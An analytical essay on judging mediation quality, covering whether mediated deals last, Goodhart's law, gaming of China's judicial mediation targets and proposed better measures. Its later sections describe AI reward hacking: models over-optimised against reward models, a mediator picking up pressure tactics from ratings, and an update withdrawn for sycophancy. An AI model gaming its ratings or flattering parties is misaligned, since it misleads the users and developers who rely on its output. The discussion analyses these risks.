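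The gap between 4% and 15% overstates what mediation achieved, because it compares the couples who reached agreement with a whole group that included both easy and hard cases. A fair test would compare all the couples who were offered mediation with those who weren't. If the couples offered mediation had split evenly between settling, failing and refusing, about 10% of them would have gone back to court, against 15% of those without an offer. The researchers also checked the refusers after 20 months and the couples without an offer after 18, so those groups had more time to file. Between a quarter and 60% of participants dropped out of the study, and nobody knows whether their agreements held.

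*Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) reports a much longer follow-up of families whom researchers had randomly assigned to mediate or litigate. Twelve years later, among parents who lived apart from their children, those who had mediated had more contact with them and more influence on their upbringing than those who had litigated. Conflict between the parents was no higher. This is strong evidence that mediation can have lasting effects on a relationship, but it is little evidence about whether parents were still following the original terms. They probably weren't, since a schedule written for a toddler rarely suits a teenager, so a good custody mediation may be one that leaves parents able to change the deal themselves.

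A study of compulsory custody mediation in York County, Pennsylvania, seems to contradict Pruitt and colleagues. Mediators and 301 litigants filled in feedback forms at the end of each session, and the researchers sent the litigants another form six to nine months later. According to Resolution Systems Institute's summary, short-term and long-term satisfaction were related, and satisfaction depended significantly on whether the parties had reached agreement.

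The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In York County, the researchers asked people how they felt on two occasions, and people who are pleased once tend to be pleased again. Pruitt and colleagues compared how people felt at the end of mediation with whether the other side kept its word. Similar scores on a second satisfaction survey therefore don't show whether the parties kept their deals.

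### The Maryland comparison

The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Impact of Alternative Dispute Resolution on Responsibility, Empowerment, Resolution, and Satisfaction* (2016) describes one of the few studies of ordinary civil claims that had both a comparison group and a follow-up. Volunteers in two Maryland courts offered parties help on the day of trial. In 88% of cases this was mediation, and in the rest it was a settlement conference, where a lawyer may recommend terms. The researchers compared 96 of these cases with 101 similar ones from days when no volunteer was available, so the parties in the comparison group had not refused mediation. They questioned the parties before and after the session or trial, telephoned them about four months later, and checked court records after a year.

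Of the cases with a volunteer, 53% ended in agreement, while 16% of the comparison cases settled without help. The researchers separated the effect of taking part from the effect of signing an agreement. The table shows both effects on three combined scores from the telephone survey, adjusted for differences between the cases. The scores have no natural unit, so only the sign and significance of each effect are easy to interpret.

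| Score several months later | Taking part | Reaching an agreement there |
|---|---|---|
| Better relationship and attitude to the other side | +0.77 (significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Outcome working, satisfied with it and the courts | +0.75 (significant) | +0.86 (significant) |
| New problems, poor follow-through by the other side | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |

People who signed an agreement had a better opinion of the outcome, but signing had no detectable link to a better relationship. Taking part in mediation was linked to a better relationship, so an agreement rate would miss the benefit to people who talked and left on better terms without settling. Neither signing nor taking part made a difference to whether people reported new problems, but only 12% reported any, which left little room for improvement.

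In the court records, after adjustment, cases that settled with a volunteer had a 21% chance of returning to court for enforcement within a year, compared with 42% for all the others. The others include cases where mediation failed, which were probably harder disputes to begin with. Only 53% of the cases with a volunteer reached an agreement, so even if the agreements caused the whole difference, offering the service would have cut returns from 42% to about 31%.

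Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers defined a return. They counted appeals and requests to set a judgment aside along with attempts to collect money, and people who settle have no verdict to appeal. Agreements that parties reached on their own showed no significant reduction in returns, but there were only 15 of them.

Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter report in *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, their journal article on the same study, that they reached only 166 of the 402 people they tried to contact. On a five-point scale, people rated their own follow-through at 4.66 on average and the other side's at 3.66. A service that asks each party whether they kept the agreement will therefore get a much higher figure than one that asks whether the other side did.

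Mediation of criminal complaints in the same state had similarly mixed results. The Maryland Judiciary found that mediated misdemeanour cases were almost five times less likely than others to return to criminal court within 12 months, but mediation had no significant effect on whether the people involved ended up in civil court.

### When the mediator's influence fades

The case that mediated agreements don't last is strongest in international conflict. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied international crises between 1918 and 2001 and argued that mediation helps the sides find a settlement they can both accept in the short run. But as the mediator's influence wanes and the sides' demands change, the agreement may prove less durable than one they would have reached alone.

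His mechanism is easiest to follow as a condition that each side's interests must meet at every moment. Let *v* be what a side gains from keeping the terms, *w* what it expects from breaking them, and *m* whatever the mediator adds, such as aid, threats or prestige. The side keeps the deal while

v + m ≥ w

Suppose a government values peace on the agreed terms at 50 and renewed war at 60, and a powerful mediator offers aid worth 20. The government signs, because 70 is more than 60. When the aid stops, *m* falls to zero but the terms stay the same, so the government now does better by fighting. Fighting can also become the better option if *w* rises, for example because the truce gave the government time to rearm.

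The same condition suggests a less damaging reading of the evidence. This government would never have signed without the mediator, so its deal would not appear among the unmediated ones, which all had to satisfy v ≥ w without help. Unmediated deals would then outlast mediated ones even if no mediator had weakened a deal. Beardsley makes the stronger claim that the artificial incentives make an agreement worse than the one the sides would otherwise have reached. Historical data can't easily separate the two readings, because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random.

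The policy conclusion depends on which reading is right. If mediators mainly add fragile deals where there would have been none, those deals should be compared with continued fighting, and a truce that lasts a year may save many lives. Beardsley accepts something like this. His book *The Mediation Dilemma* warns that mediated concessions often prove impossible to sustain, but a review in The National notes that he acknowledges in the final chapter that mediation "can be strictly better" even when it makes the long-term outlook grim.

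Another response is to keep *m* from falling. Barbara Walter argues in *Committing to Peace* that ending a civil war takes credible guarantees as well as a settlement of the issues, because a rebel army that disarms can no longer punish a government that breaks its word. She found that negotiations almost always succeeded when a third party helped to enforce or verify the transition, and almost always failed when none did. Some of this difference could be selection, since outside powers may prefer to send monitors where peace already looks likely, but the difference is so large that selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

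Small claims settlements in Maine had this kind of guarantee because each became a court judgment. Private settlements are usually only contracts, so a party whose opponent stops paying has to start a new claim. The compliance rates of 62% to 90% in court programmes may therefore not apply to private online services.

### Promises made through software

An AI mediator influences the parties through reminders, deadlines, repeated proposals and the way it frames each side's chances. This influence stops when the parties close the application, but a payment plan may run for a year. By Beardsley's logic, the deals most at risk are those that someone accepted only because of the software's influence. A mediator that produces more of these deals could raise the agreement rate while lowering the share of deals kept. A system that finds a trade both sides value, as Hale and Gratch's mediator often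 tried to do, raises *v* instead of *m* and should not have this problem.

The best-known experiments with AI mediators cannot test whether deals last, because their participants didn't promise to do anything. For a group statement, the closest equivalent would be whether participants still endorsed it a month later.

Research on human mediators gives reasons to expect both better and worse results from software. In New York, the deals that held were those whose respondents felt that the process was fair and that all the problems had come out. A chatbot that lets people type for as long as they like, at any hour, might help bring out all the problems. But Adri works mostly in private exchanges, which amount to a permanent caucus, and mediators in Maine rarely used caucuses. Pruitt's 1995 account of the New York cases describes caucus sessions with a great deal of hostility and very little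 joint problem solving. The mediators may have separated people because they were already hostile, so the caucus need not have been the cause. Still, a service that never brings the parties together gives them little chance to solve problems jointly.

Whether a deal lasts matters most to people who will go on dealing with each other, such as neighbours or separated parents. For a one-off debt between strangers, durability means little more than the money being paid.

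McEwen and Maiman thought a mediator's presence made a promise semi-public, which helped people feel bound by it. A tenant who clicks "accept" on her phone has consented just as freely, perhaps more so, but nobody has watched her do it. If having a witness matters, people will break deals made through software more often than identical deals made in a room, and an agreement rate would not show the difference.

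## What happens when the score becomes the target

If mediators who listen well also tend to settle more cases, a court's settlement rates are some evidence of how well they listen. Once the court pays or promotes mediators by that rate, Goodhart's law applies. Mediators then have reasons to raise the rate in ways unrelated to listening, and they can do so without being dishonest.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

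David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail once people or systems select for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens whenever a score contains error, because the top scorer tends to be a candidate whose error was favourable. If a court gives a prize to the mediator with the highest settlement rate, the winner is probably good at the job and probably also had easy cases.

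The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a system writes 16 drafts of a group statement and scores each one, with

score = quality + error

If a draft's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 drafts has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average, and the winner's expected quality is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean.

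A developer who reports the winner's score as its quality therefore reports twice its actual quality. Choosing by score was still worthwhile, because a draft picked at random has an expected quality of zero, and even a perfect judge's pick would have an expected quality of only 1.77. The developer can correct the overstatement by discounting the winning score or by having people rate the winner afresh. The Habermas Machine uses the second method, since participants rate the statements that its reward model has picked.

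Extremal failure occurs when a score tracks quality over its ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among courts that settle between 40% and 60% of mediated cases, those with higher rates may well have better mediators. A court that settles 100% is more likely to have parties who feel unable to refuse, which is why McEwen and Maiman treated refusals as evidence of consent. The safest course is to stop trying to raise the score before it leaves the range in which someone has checked it against quality.

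Causal failure occurs when people assume that raising a score will raise quality because the two are correlated. In Massachusetts, parties who had settled were more satisfied than those who had not, but a reasonable offer may have caused both the settlement and the satisfaction. If so, when a manager tells mediators to get more signatures and offers are no better than before, the settlement rate will rise but satisfaction will stay the same or fall. Unlike more exit surveys, an experiment that pushed for more settlements in some cases and measured satisfaction in all of them would reveal the mistake in advance.

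Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. Suppose an online service gives a badge to landlords who settle nine out of ten disputes. At first the badge goes to reasonable landlords. Then a landlord who never intends to pay learns that he can earn it by accepting every proposal, and tenants who trust the badge are worse off than they would be without it.

### China's assessment of its judges

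The fullest evidence of what happens when a mediation rate becomes a target comes from China, where judges mediate the cases before them. Fei (2015) explains in *The role of the law in Chinese judicial mediation* that the judge can urge the parties to settle at every stage, and that parties who refuse argue their case before the same judge. Unlike a mediator in the usual sense, the judge who proposes the terms can also impose an outcome.

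The case for the policy had some merit. Even the critical essay excerpted in China Digital Times' *China's Turn Against Law* (2011) acknowledges that the new emphasis on mediation might produce useful alternatives to trial for rural parties and judges. *In the Name of Mediation* (Li, 2015) reports that the number of cases Chinese courts mediated fell steeply before 2004, then rose sharply until 2011.

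In 2008 the Supreme People's Court began piloting a system for scoring the work of every court in the country, and in 2011 it formally introduced the system. The system combined 31 indices, grouped under fairness, efficiency and impact, into one overall score. Judges, divisions and whole courts received scores. A judge's score helped determine the year-end bonus, which in some courts was as large as the base salary, and a poor result on an important index could lead to a fine, a transfer or a demotion.

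The system had no pass mark, so a court could do well only by beating its neighbours, and even good results left it under pressure to improve. One busy court in a wealthy coastal city found that higher courts had overturned or sent back 102 of its decisions in five quarters. That was a rate of 0.65%, yet the court ranked last in the city.

The mediation rate was only a small part of the total score. *An Uphill Battle* (2016), an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that the mediation rate made up 8%, and the rate of withdrawn cases 6%, of a group worth 30% of the overall score, so they directly contributed 2.4 and 1.8 points out of 100. It also reports that the two indices penalising courts for overturned decisions made up 19% and 21% of the fairness group, which was 40% of the total, so they contributed 7.6 and 8.4 points.

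Those 16 points also pushed judges toward mediation, because nobody can appeal a mediated settlement. A judge who was unsure of the law, or who expected the loser to appeal, could avoid an appeal by getting the parties to settle. Deleting the mediation rate from the list would have left most of the incentive in place. Anyone designing a score also has to consider what behaviour the other measures reward.

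Fei gives the national share of first-instance civil and commercial cases that ended in mediation or withdrawal:

| Year | Mediated or withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 62.0% |
| 2010 | 65.3% |
| 2011 | 67.3% |
| 2012 | 64.6% |

The rate rose about five points in two years and then fell nearly three, a modest change for such a large campaign. Newspapers reported much more dramatic local figures. They praised courts with rates above 60%, a tribunal head who mediated 98% of his cases, and a rural tribunal that closed 50 cases in the first half of 2008, all by mediation. Zhang Jiajun, a law professor at Zhengzhou University, compared these reports with court data in *民事诉讼调解结案率实证研究* (2012), an empirical study of mediation rates. In Zhang's data, the rate generally stayed below 60% at every level of court and for every type of case, and it rose unevenly.

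### How courts raised the number

Some of the increase came from reclassifying cases. When parties settled privately, the plaintiff usually withdrew the claim, and the court recorded a withdrawal. In the coastal court's province, the mediation rate had a weight of 12% in the total score and the withdrawal rate 5%. In 2012, a senior official therefore asked judges in the court's internal newsletter to do their best to have such parties close their cases through court mediation instead. If each rate entered the total at its stated weight, recording ten in every 100 cases as mediated instead of withdrawn would raise the score by 0.7 points without settling any more disputes.

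This trick could not have raised the national figures in the table, because they already combine mediated and withdrawn cases. A combined measure is harder to manipulate this way, but a court can still improve its score by persuading people to drop their claims.

Other courts raised their scores by choosing which procedure to use for a case. Chinese courts try simple cases under a simplified procedure, with one judge, and harder ones under a standard procedure, with a panel. Mediating a standard case counted for more, so some courts started most cases under the simplified procedure and moved a case to the standard one when it was about to settle, even though it no longer needed a panel. Cases that would not settle stayed under the simplified procedure, where they lowered the score less.

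Judges could also use mediation to excuse delays. The system penalised them for cases that ran past a six-month limit, but time spent on mediation could be excluded. When the coastal court examined 200 overdue cases, it complained that a few judges had recorded mediation several times as the reason for delay, although the files contained no details of any mediation.

*Much Cry and Little Wool* (Xin, 2013) describes the incentives at a much poorer court in north-western China, which Xin visited twice in 2012 and calls W Court. The court above it wanted 80% of civil cases mediated or withdrawn. W Court paid judges a bonus of 120 yuan for each case they closed by judgment, 180 yuan for each one they mediated, and 220 yuan if the parties carried out the mediated agreement immediately. A new judge earned around 1,500 yuan a month, and each judge handled about 100 cases a year. Mediating 50 cases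 instead of deciding them would have earned a new judge an extra 3,000 yuan, about two months' salary.

W Court reported up the hierarchy that it had mediated an average of 80.8% of its marriage and family cases in 2011 and 2012, just over the target. When Xin calculated the rate from individual judges' own monthly records, she got 69.5% in one tribunal and 57.6% in another. Some of the gap may arise because one figure includes withdrawals and the other doesn't.

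A court could record a success without resolving the dispute. One plaintiff had sued for divorce, lost, and sued again a few days before the end of the six months in which the law barred a second attempt. The judges told him to drop the case and wait another six months. He would still be married and would have to start again, but, as Xin points out, his withdrawal would improve both the closure rate and the rate of mediated and withdrawn cases, with no effort from the court.

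Another couple wanted a divorce, but neither wanted custody of their 18-month-old daughter. The judge tried to mediate before the trial, as it opened, and after it ended, at one point suggesting adoption to find out how far each parent would go. The case eventually closed as mediated. Most of the bargaining was about whether the father would pay 1,000 or 1,500 yuan a month, and the child's right to see the other parent got little attention. The three attempts do not prove that the bonus was the motive, because a careful judge might also have made them to avoid a ruling that would have suited everyone badly.

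*Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from long fieldwork at a court in central China. The court used all its discretion to raise its mediation rate as much as possible at the lowest cost and risk to itself. This undermined the purpose of the policy and wasted scarce staff time on unnecessary mediation, some of it far from any courtroom. In two other courts, Li found that "court mediation" had become a label for activities that differed substantially from what the policy was meant to encourage.

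The evidence of pressure on parties is more anecdotal. In *People's Congress Representatives Criticize SPC's Mediation Policy*, Wang Yijun and colleagues report that Peng Xuefeng, a member of China's national legislature, complained that some courts were aiming for a 100% mediation rate, with no judgments. One judge said he would kneel and beg a party to settle. *An Uphill Battle* argues that courts pressed for settlements, sometimes regardless of what the parties wanted, even though the law requires mediation to be voluntary.

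Such pressure was easy to apply because the judge who mediated a case could also decide it. Fei studied 100 mediations that the Supreme People's Court had published as models for other judges. In 33 of them, the law played practically no part. In the other 67, judges used the law in various ways, and some hinted at how they would rule in order to induce a settlement. Such a hint comes from the person who will decide the case, unlike a mediator's forecast of what a court might do. The model cases also show judges taking trouble to help, for example by finding one party a job or raising money for medical bills, so some of the extra settlements may have been good ones.

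Li and a co-author (2017) compared judges who mediate in China and the Netherlands. The judges used similar techniques, but the Dutch litigants were generally satisfied and the Chinese litigants less so. Li and the co-author attribute the difference to the judges' motives for mediating, how they mediated and the wider judicial environment. Interviews cannot separate these causes, but the finding suggests that a mediator's skill matters less to the parties when the mediator has another goal.

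### Whether the agreements held

If the debtor ignores a mediated agreement, it has to go through compulsory enforcement, as a judgment does. The share of agreements that needed enforcement would be the best test of the campaign, but no national figure seems to be available. One county court's 2012 report was titled "When Court Mediation Meets Difficulties in Enforcement", so judges knew of the problem. The press credited one model judge with an 80% mediation rate and voluntary compliance above 95%, but newspapers chose such judges for their numbers, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary cases.

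The assessment system included an index for judgments that the losing party carried out voluntarily, which comes close to measuring durability. Many local courts, including the coastal one, ignored the target for this index because they thought it was too unrealistic. With 31 measures, people concentrate on those that carry the most weight or are easiest to change.

Courts also had targets for enforcement, which debtors could exploit. *An Uphill Battle* gives the example of a claimant who wins two million yuan but agrees to take one million when the defendant won't pay, for fear of getting nothing. Courts were scored on how quickly and completely they finished enforcement, so a debtor who delayed long enough could expect the court to press the creditor to accept less. This is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial failure.

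W Court paid a higher bonus for agreements that the parties carried out immediately. This was a sensible correction because it rewarded some of the result that mattered, but it could also have encouraged judges to prefer small sums that a defendant could pay that day.

### What replaced the rankings

The overall national score rose year after year, then slipped slightly in 2014. At the end of that year the Supreme People's Court dropped the whole system, partly because lower courts had asked it to. It gave little explanation beyond remarks about the "reification of data". *People's Court Daily*, the court system's newspaper, reported the end of the national ranking on 27 December.

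Policy on mediation had already begun to change. Zhang Weiping writes in *中国的诉讼调解*, a survey of court mediation in China, that after the Communist Party's 2012 congress the authorities put less emphasis on mediation and more on resolving disputes by law, and that scholars and judges began to question excessive mediation. In *中国特色诉讼调解制度之７０年变迁与改革展望* (2019), a study of 70 years of court mediation, Gu Jiajie finds that the mediation rate followed official policy. Gu argues that the policy gave judges an incentive but had little influence on what the parties chose. If Gu is right, the target mostly changed how judges behaved and did much less to make litigants want to settle.

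The courts went back to measuring efficiency by the clearance rate, which compares the number of cases closed with the number of new ones. They had abandoned that measure earlier because many courts kept their rates high by making it hard to file a case after October. Judges said little had changed, and in many courts a reminder now flashes on a judge's screen when a case is overdue.

Official reports still feature mediation figures prominently, now as totals. AFD China's *Chinese Courts Boost Pretrial Mediation, Resolve 4.32 Million Disputes In 2025* (2026) reports that pretrial mediation grew by an average of 28% a quarter. China Daily reports that partner organisations mediated 985,000 cases in 2025 under court guidance. Neither figure shows how many agreements the parties kept.

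Most of the Chinese evidence comes from a handful of courts and from critics of the policy, and there was no comparable group of courts without targets. Many parties may have been better off for settling, but we cannot tell from the rising overall score, because better work, reclassified cases or pressure would each have produced the same rise.

### A mediator trained on ratings

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train an AI model on ratings, makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The Supreme People's Court did something similar when it told courts at every level to study its 100 model mediations. Either method can spread bad habits along with good ones. If judges settled some of those cases by wearing people down, other judges could learn to do the same.

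The ratings also omit things, such as whether the deal lasted, and a model receives no correction for what they omit. For example, participants in the Habermas Machine experiments tended to prefer longer statements. If they did so because longer statements usually covered more of their opinions, a model that learned to add padding would raise its score without covering more opinions, which would be a causal failure.

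An AI mediator trained on the parties' ratings at least has to win their approval, which is an advantage over the Chinese indices. The fairness group in those indices contained no ratings by litigants, and judges told researchers that such ratings would be worthless because losers always call a judgment unfair. The mediator also cannot improve its score by moving a case to another docket unless its operator gives it control of the records.

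A model has no career to protect, so it has no motive of its own to deceive a superior. That removes much of what went wrong in China, but training can produce the same behaviour without the motive. Anyone who moved a case between dockets at the coastal court must have known why, whereas a model can come to mention deadlines more often just because messages that mentioned them tended to precede acceptance, without anyone intending it.

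People also resist bad targets. Chinese judges complained, legislators publicly criticised the policy, and lower courts asked for the system to end. These objections gave the Supreme People's Court information that its index did not. A trained model will not object when its reward begins to favour the wrong thing. Its developers have complete transcripts, which the Chinese authorities lacked, but they have to look for the problem themselves.

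The biggest difference between judges and AI developers is how many tactics they can try. A judge at W Court handled about 100 cases a year and could try only a few. Developers can run thousands of simulated mediations and keep whatever scores best. The more tactics they try, the more likely they are to keep one that scores well because of a rare scoring error.

The example of the 16 drafts shows how this can happen. With 1,000 drafts and nothing else changed, the winner's expected score would be 4.6 and its expected quality 2.3, so generating more drafts would help. Now suppose that each draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a phrase to which the reward model wrongly gives ten extra points. With 16 drafts, the phrase seldom appears, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.2. With 1,000 drafts, the phrase appears 63% of the time, and a draft containing it nearly always wins.

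| Drafts | Expected score of winner | Expected quality of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

The score has more than tripled while the quality has fallen. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the extra search had been a great success. This result depends on my choice of a large and rare error, and it would not occur if the score's errors were all small and evenly spread.

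### Experiments on over-optimisation

Experiments with language models have found this pattern in other kinds of writing. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, trained a reward model on people's preferences between summaries, then optimised a language model against it to different degrees. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation, even though the reward model predicted further gains.

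Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a model is optimised against a proxy score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. Increasing the smaller models' size and training data reduced the problem. Because the large model stood in for people, the results show how the gap between a proxy and its target grows, but not where the peak would be with human raters.

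A similar failure reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. An AI mediator that privately flattered each party about the strength of their case could earn good ratings from both and make a deal harder to reach.

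No published experiment appears to have tested over-optimisation of predicted endorsement in consensus writing. Bakker and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues optimised only lightly, with 16 drafts per statement, and people made the final judgement. Their results suggest that selection at this level helps. The risk is greater for systems that optimise more heavily or that rely on AI ratings, as Wei and colleagues' mediator and Habermolt do.

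The missing experiment would be simple to run with the Habermas Machine's procedure. Researchers could select the best of 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 drafts for each group, then ask its members to rate the four winners without knowing which was which. If actual endorsement kept rising along with predicted endorsement, it would be safe to use the reward model to choose among at least 4,096 drafts. If actual endorsement levelled off or fell, that point would set a limit on the number of drafts. Outside raters could also check whether the winners became vaguer as the number of drafts grew.

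## Other ways to measure mediation quality

Agreement rates and endorsement both rise when people say yes, whatever their reasons. Other measures have different weaknesses. For instance, lowering a party's expectations can make her more satisfied with a deal, but it won't increase the amount she has received six months later. Checking several measures together therefore makes a false success easier to spot.

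### Scoring the terms

An evaluator who knows what each side cares about can calculate joint gains and see whether a deal missed a useful trade. Each party can show its priorities in a few minutes by dividing 100 points among the issues, as Hale and Gratch asked their sellers to do. Software may be able to infer priorities from a conversation instead. In one scenario in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI system that prepares people for mediation estimated their preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators.

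The points cover only the issues that someone thought to list. In the deposit dispute, nobody would have put points on the tenant leaving a week early unless someone had asked about it. Preferences can also change during the talks. *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2002) found this when people played a student and a financial aid officer bargaining over a loan. If a party's priorities have changed by the end, she may have learned something or talked herself into the deal, and the points don't show which.

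A mediator judged on joint gains would benefit from recording the parties' priorities after seeing the deal, so someone else should record them before the mediation starts.

Joint gains also ignore who receives the points. An evaluator can correct for that by working out each side's gain over walking away:

gain = value of the deal to that side − value to that side of having no deal

The table applies this to three possible deals in Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute, using the average seller's priorities. In each deal the buyer removes the bad review and the seller's own review stays up. Walking away is worth 14 points to the buyer and 55 to the seller if nothing changes afterwards.

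| Deal | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, no apologies | +43 | −9 | 103 |
| Full refund, both apologise | +56 | +6 | 131 |
| Partial refund, both apologise | +27.5 | +25.5 | 122 |

The full refund with apologies has the highest combined score, but the partial refund with apologies gives more points to whichever side gains less. The scoring assumes that apologizing is no loss to the person who does it, which is doubtful in a bitter quarrel.

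The hard part is estimating what each side would get without a deal. In the earlier £10,000 claim, a trial costs each side £1,000. A claimant who puts her chance of winning at 70% expects £6,000 from a trial, so a £5,000 settlement looks to her like a £1,000 loss. If her true chance is 50%, the same settlement is a £1,000 gain. An independent lawyer's estimate would probably be more accurate but would cost more. Mediators could also raise the measured gain without improving any deal, by persuading both sides that their cases are weak. An evaluator should therefore record the estimates before the mediator speaks to anyone.

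Experts can also review the terms. A lawyer may notice that a tenant gave up money the law clearly entitled her to. Her own ratings won't reflect that loss if she never knew about the entitlement. If three lawyers each spent 20 minutes per agreement on 100 agreements, the review would take 100 hours in total, and their opinions would sometimes differ.

If reviewers' grades affected mediators' pay, mediators would avoid unusual trades, which are often the source of joint gains. Reviewing a random sample is safer if reviewers use it to find agreements that look badly one-sided and then ask the parties about them.

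### Asking the parties better questions

The best-developed questionnaire for rating a negotiation is the Subjective Value Inventory. To create it, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what mattered to them in their own negotiations (*What do people value when they negotiate?*, 2006). Half did not mention the tangible terms. Experts sorted the answers into groups, and the researchers then wrote 16 questions: four about the outcome, four about the person's feelings about themselves (such as whether they lost face), four about the process and four about the relationship.

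In one study, 104 business students negotiated a sale of recycling equipment in an exercise scored with points, and gave four sets of ratings. Ratings of satisfaction with the outcome had a correlation of only 0.25 with the points a student earned, accounting for about 6% of the variation. The other three sets had no significant correlation with points. Ratings are therefore weak evidence that the terms were good.

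The inventory ratings were better than points at predicting whom people wanted to work with. Weeks later, the students rated their former opponents as possible teammates for an exercise that counted toward their grades. Those who had given higher ratings on the inventory were more willing to team up with the same person, while the points they had earned made no significant difference. The inventory ratings did not correlate significantly with personality traits, so a cheerful temperament probably doesn't explain the result.

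Two later studies linked people's feelings about a negotiation to what happened afterwards. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated in two rounds. Those who felt better about the first round got better results in the second, individually and jointly, even after controlling for the economic results of the first. *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) found that people's ratings of their job offer negotiations predicted how they felt a year later. Those who gave higher ratings were more satisfied with their job and pay and had less intention of leaving. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on these outcomes.

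These studies are the best evidence for keeping the parties' own ratings, because the ratings predicted something that the terms of the deal did not. The second-round result is the most convincing, since the later measure was performance rather than another opinion. The job survey is weaker, because people who liked an employer from the start may have rated both the negotiation and the job highly. None of the studies involved a mediator or measured whether people kept a deal. In Pruitt's follow-up of community mediations, satisfaction at the end did not predict compliance. The ratings probably matter most for people who will deal with each other again.

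Mediators could also manipulate the ratings. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu cite experiments in which people who aimed higher got better results but felt less satisfied. A mediator who wanted high ratings could lower people's expectations, for example by telling a claimant at the start that she would be lucky to get £500 so that she is pleased with £700. *Parallel and Divergent Predictors of Objective and Subjective Value in Negotiation* describes a class of factors that improve the economic result while lowering satisfaction, or the reverse. Elfenbein and Curhan, in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, discuss tactics that raise or lower the other side's ratings.

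Comparing ratings with each side's gain over walking away would expose some of this. Someone other than the mediator should also send the questionnaire to everyone who took part, a few days after the session. A service that surveys only people who settled will get higher ratings. *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2005), a version of the inventory used in teaching, asks people to answer as many questions as possible even if they did not reach agreement.

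A comprehension test checks what the parties think they agreed to, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure. Each party separately answers a few questions, such as who pays, how much, by when, and what happens if they don't. The evaluator compares the answers with the agreement's text and with each other. In the pub dispute, the term "Music will end an hour before closing time" would fail if the neighbours wrote 9 p.m. and the owner wrote 11 p.m. Evaluators could test a group statement the same way, by asking each member what it implies for a particular case.

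This test takes only a few minutes and can catch ambiguity before anyone signs. It doesn't show whether a party understood her alternatives, so it should also include a question about what she thinks would happen if she refused. A mediator could game the test by coaching people on the answers or by preferring simple terms to better but more complicated ones. It helps if someone else writes the questions and the mediator doesn't see them in advance.

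### Following up on deals

The most direct way to measure durability is to check months later whether each side did what it promised. This is slow, and researchers cannot reach many of the participants, as happened in the Maryland study. Payment records and court files are cheaper to use and don't depend on memory, but they cover only money and lawsuits.

An operator judged on compliance could favour deals that are easy to keep. If every landlord pays a $100 settlement and only 80% pay a $900 one, the small settlements have better compliance, but tenants get an average of $100 from them and $720 from the larger ones. Reporting what each side received, along with the compliance rate, addresses this problem. An operator could also turn away people who look unlikely to pay, such as tenants with irregular incomes, so the operator should also report how many people it refused.

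### What courts could collect and publish

Courts could gather many of these measures routinely, and Nancy Welsh has set out how. In *But Is It Good* (2021), she examined the public reports of every American state court system. Georgia and Idaho published no figures on civil cases. About a third of the states published the numbers of cases filed and closed, and sometimes pending, but not how the cases ended. Only 13 listed settlement or voluntary dismissal as an outcome.

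Reporting outcomes by stage shows how cases closed, which a single total of closed cases would hide. Illinois courts, for example, run a compulsory arbitration programme whose awards the parties can reject, and they publish what happens at each stage. In 2019, 58% of the cases that closed in the programme did so before the hearing, and only 9% did so because the parties accepted the award.

Welsh proposes a basic list that every court should collect and publish:

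- the number of cases eligible for mediation or another such process
- the number referred to it
- the number that went through it
- the number and percentage that settled
- litigants' views of the fairness of the process and the outcome, their control over the outcome, and the court's trustworthiness

Publishing the first four together would stop a court from quoting only its most flattering settlement rate. But Welsh argues that even the whole list would not show whether the results were fair. She would add the terms of each outcome, including dollar amounts, the demographics of the parties and the mediators, and the number of cases that return to court because someone did not comply. She worries most about groups getting worse results because of who they are. For example, the combined data could show that tenants from one ethnic group settled similar deposit claims for 20% less than others,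 which no single file would show.

She also wants courts to check periodically how mediations work in practice, including whether parties have lawyers, how much time they spend in caucus, and when mediators recommend terms. Courts would collect the same data on trials, judges' settlement conferences and lawyers' negotiations for comparison. The comparison would not be random, because different kinds of cases go to trial and to mediation.

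Welsh (2020), in *Bringing Transparency and Accountability (with a Dash of Competition)*, calls for legislation to make the collection and publication of mediation data compulsory. Voluntary reporting has produced figures that readers can't compare. Michigan, for example, groups settled cases with uncontested cases and defaults. Her argument also extends to private services that rely on courts to enforce their agreements. She does not discuss AI mediators, but her argument would seem to cover an online service whose users can sue over a broken settlement.

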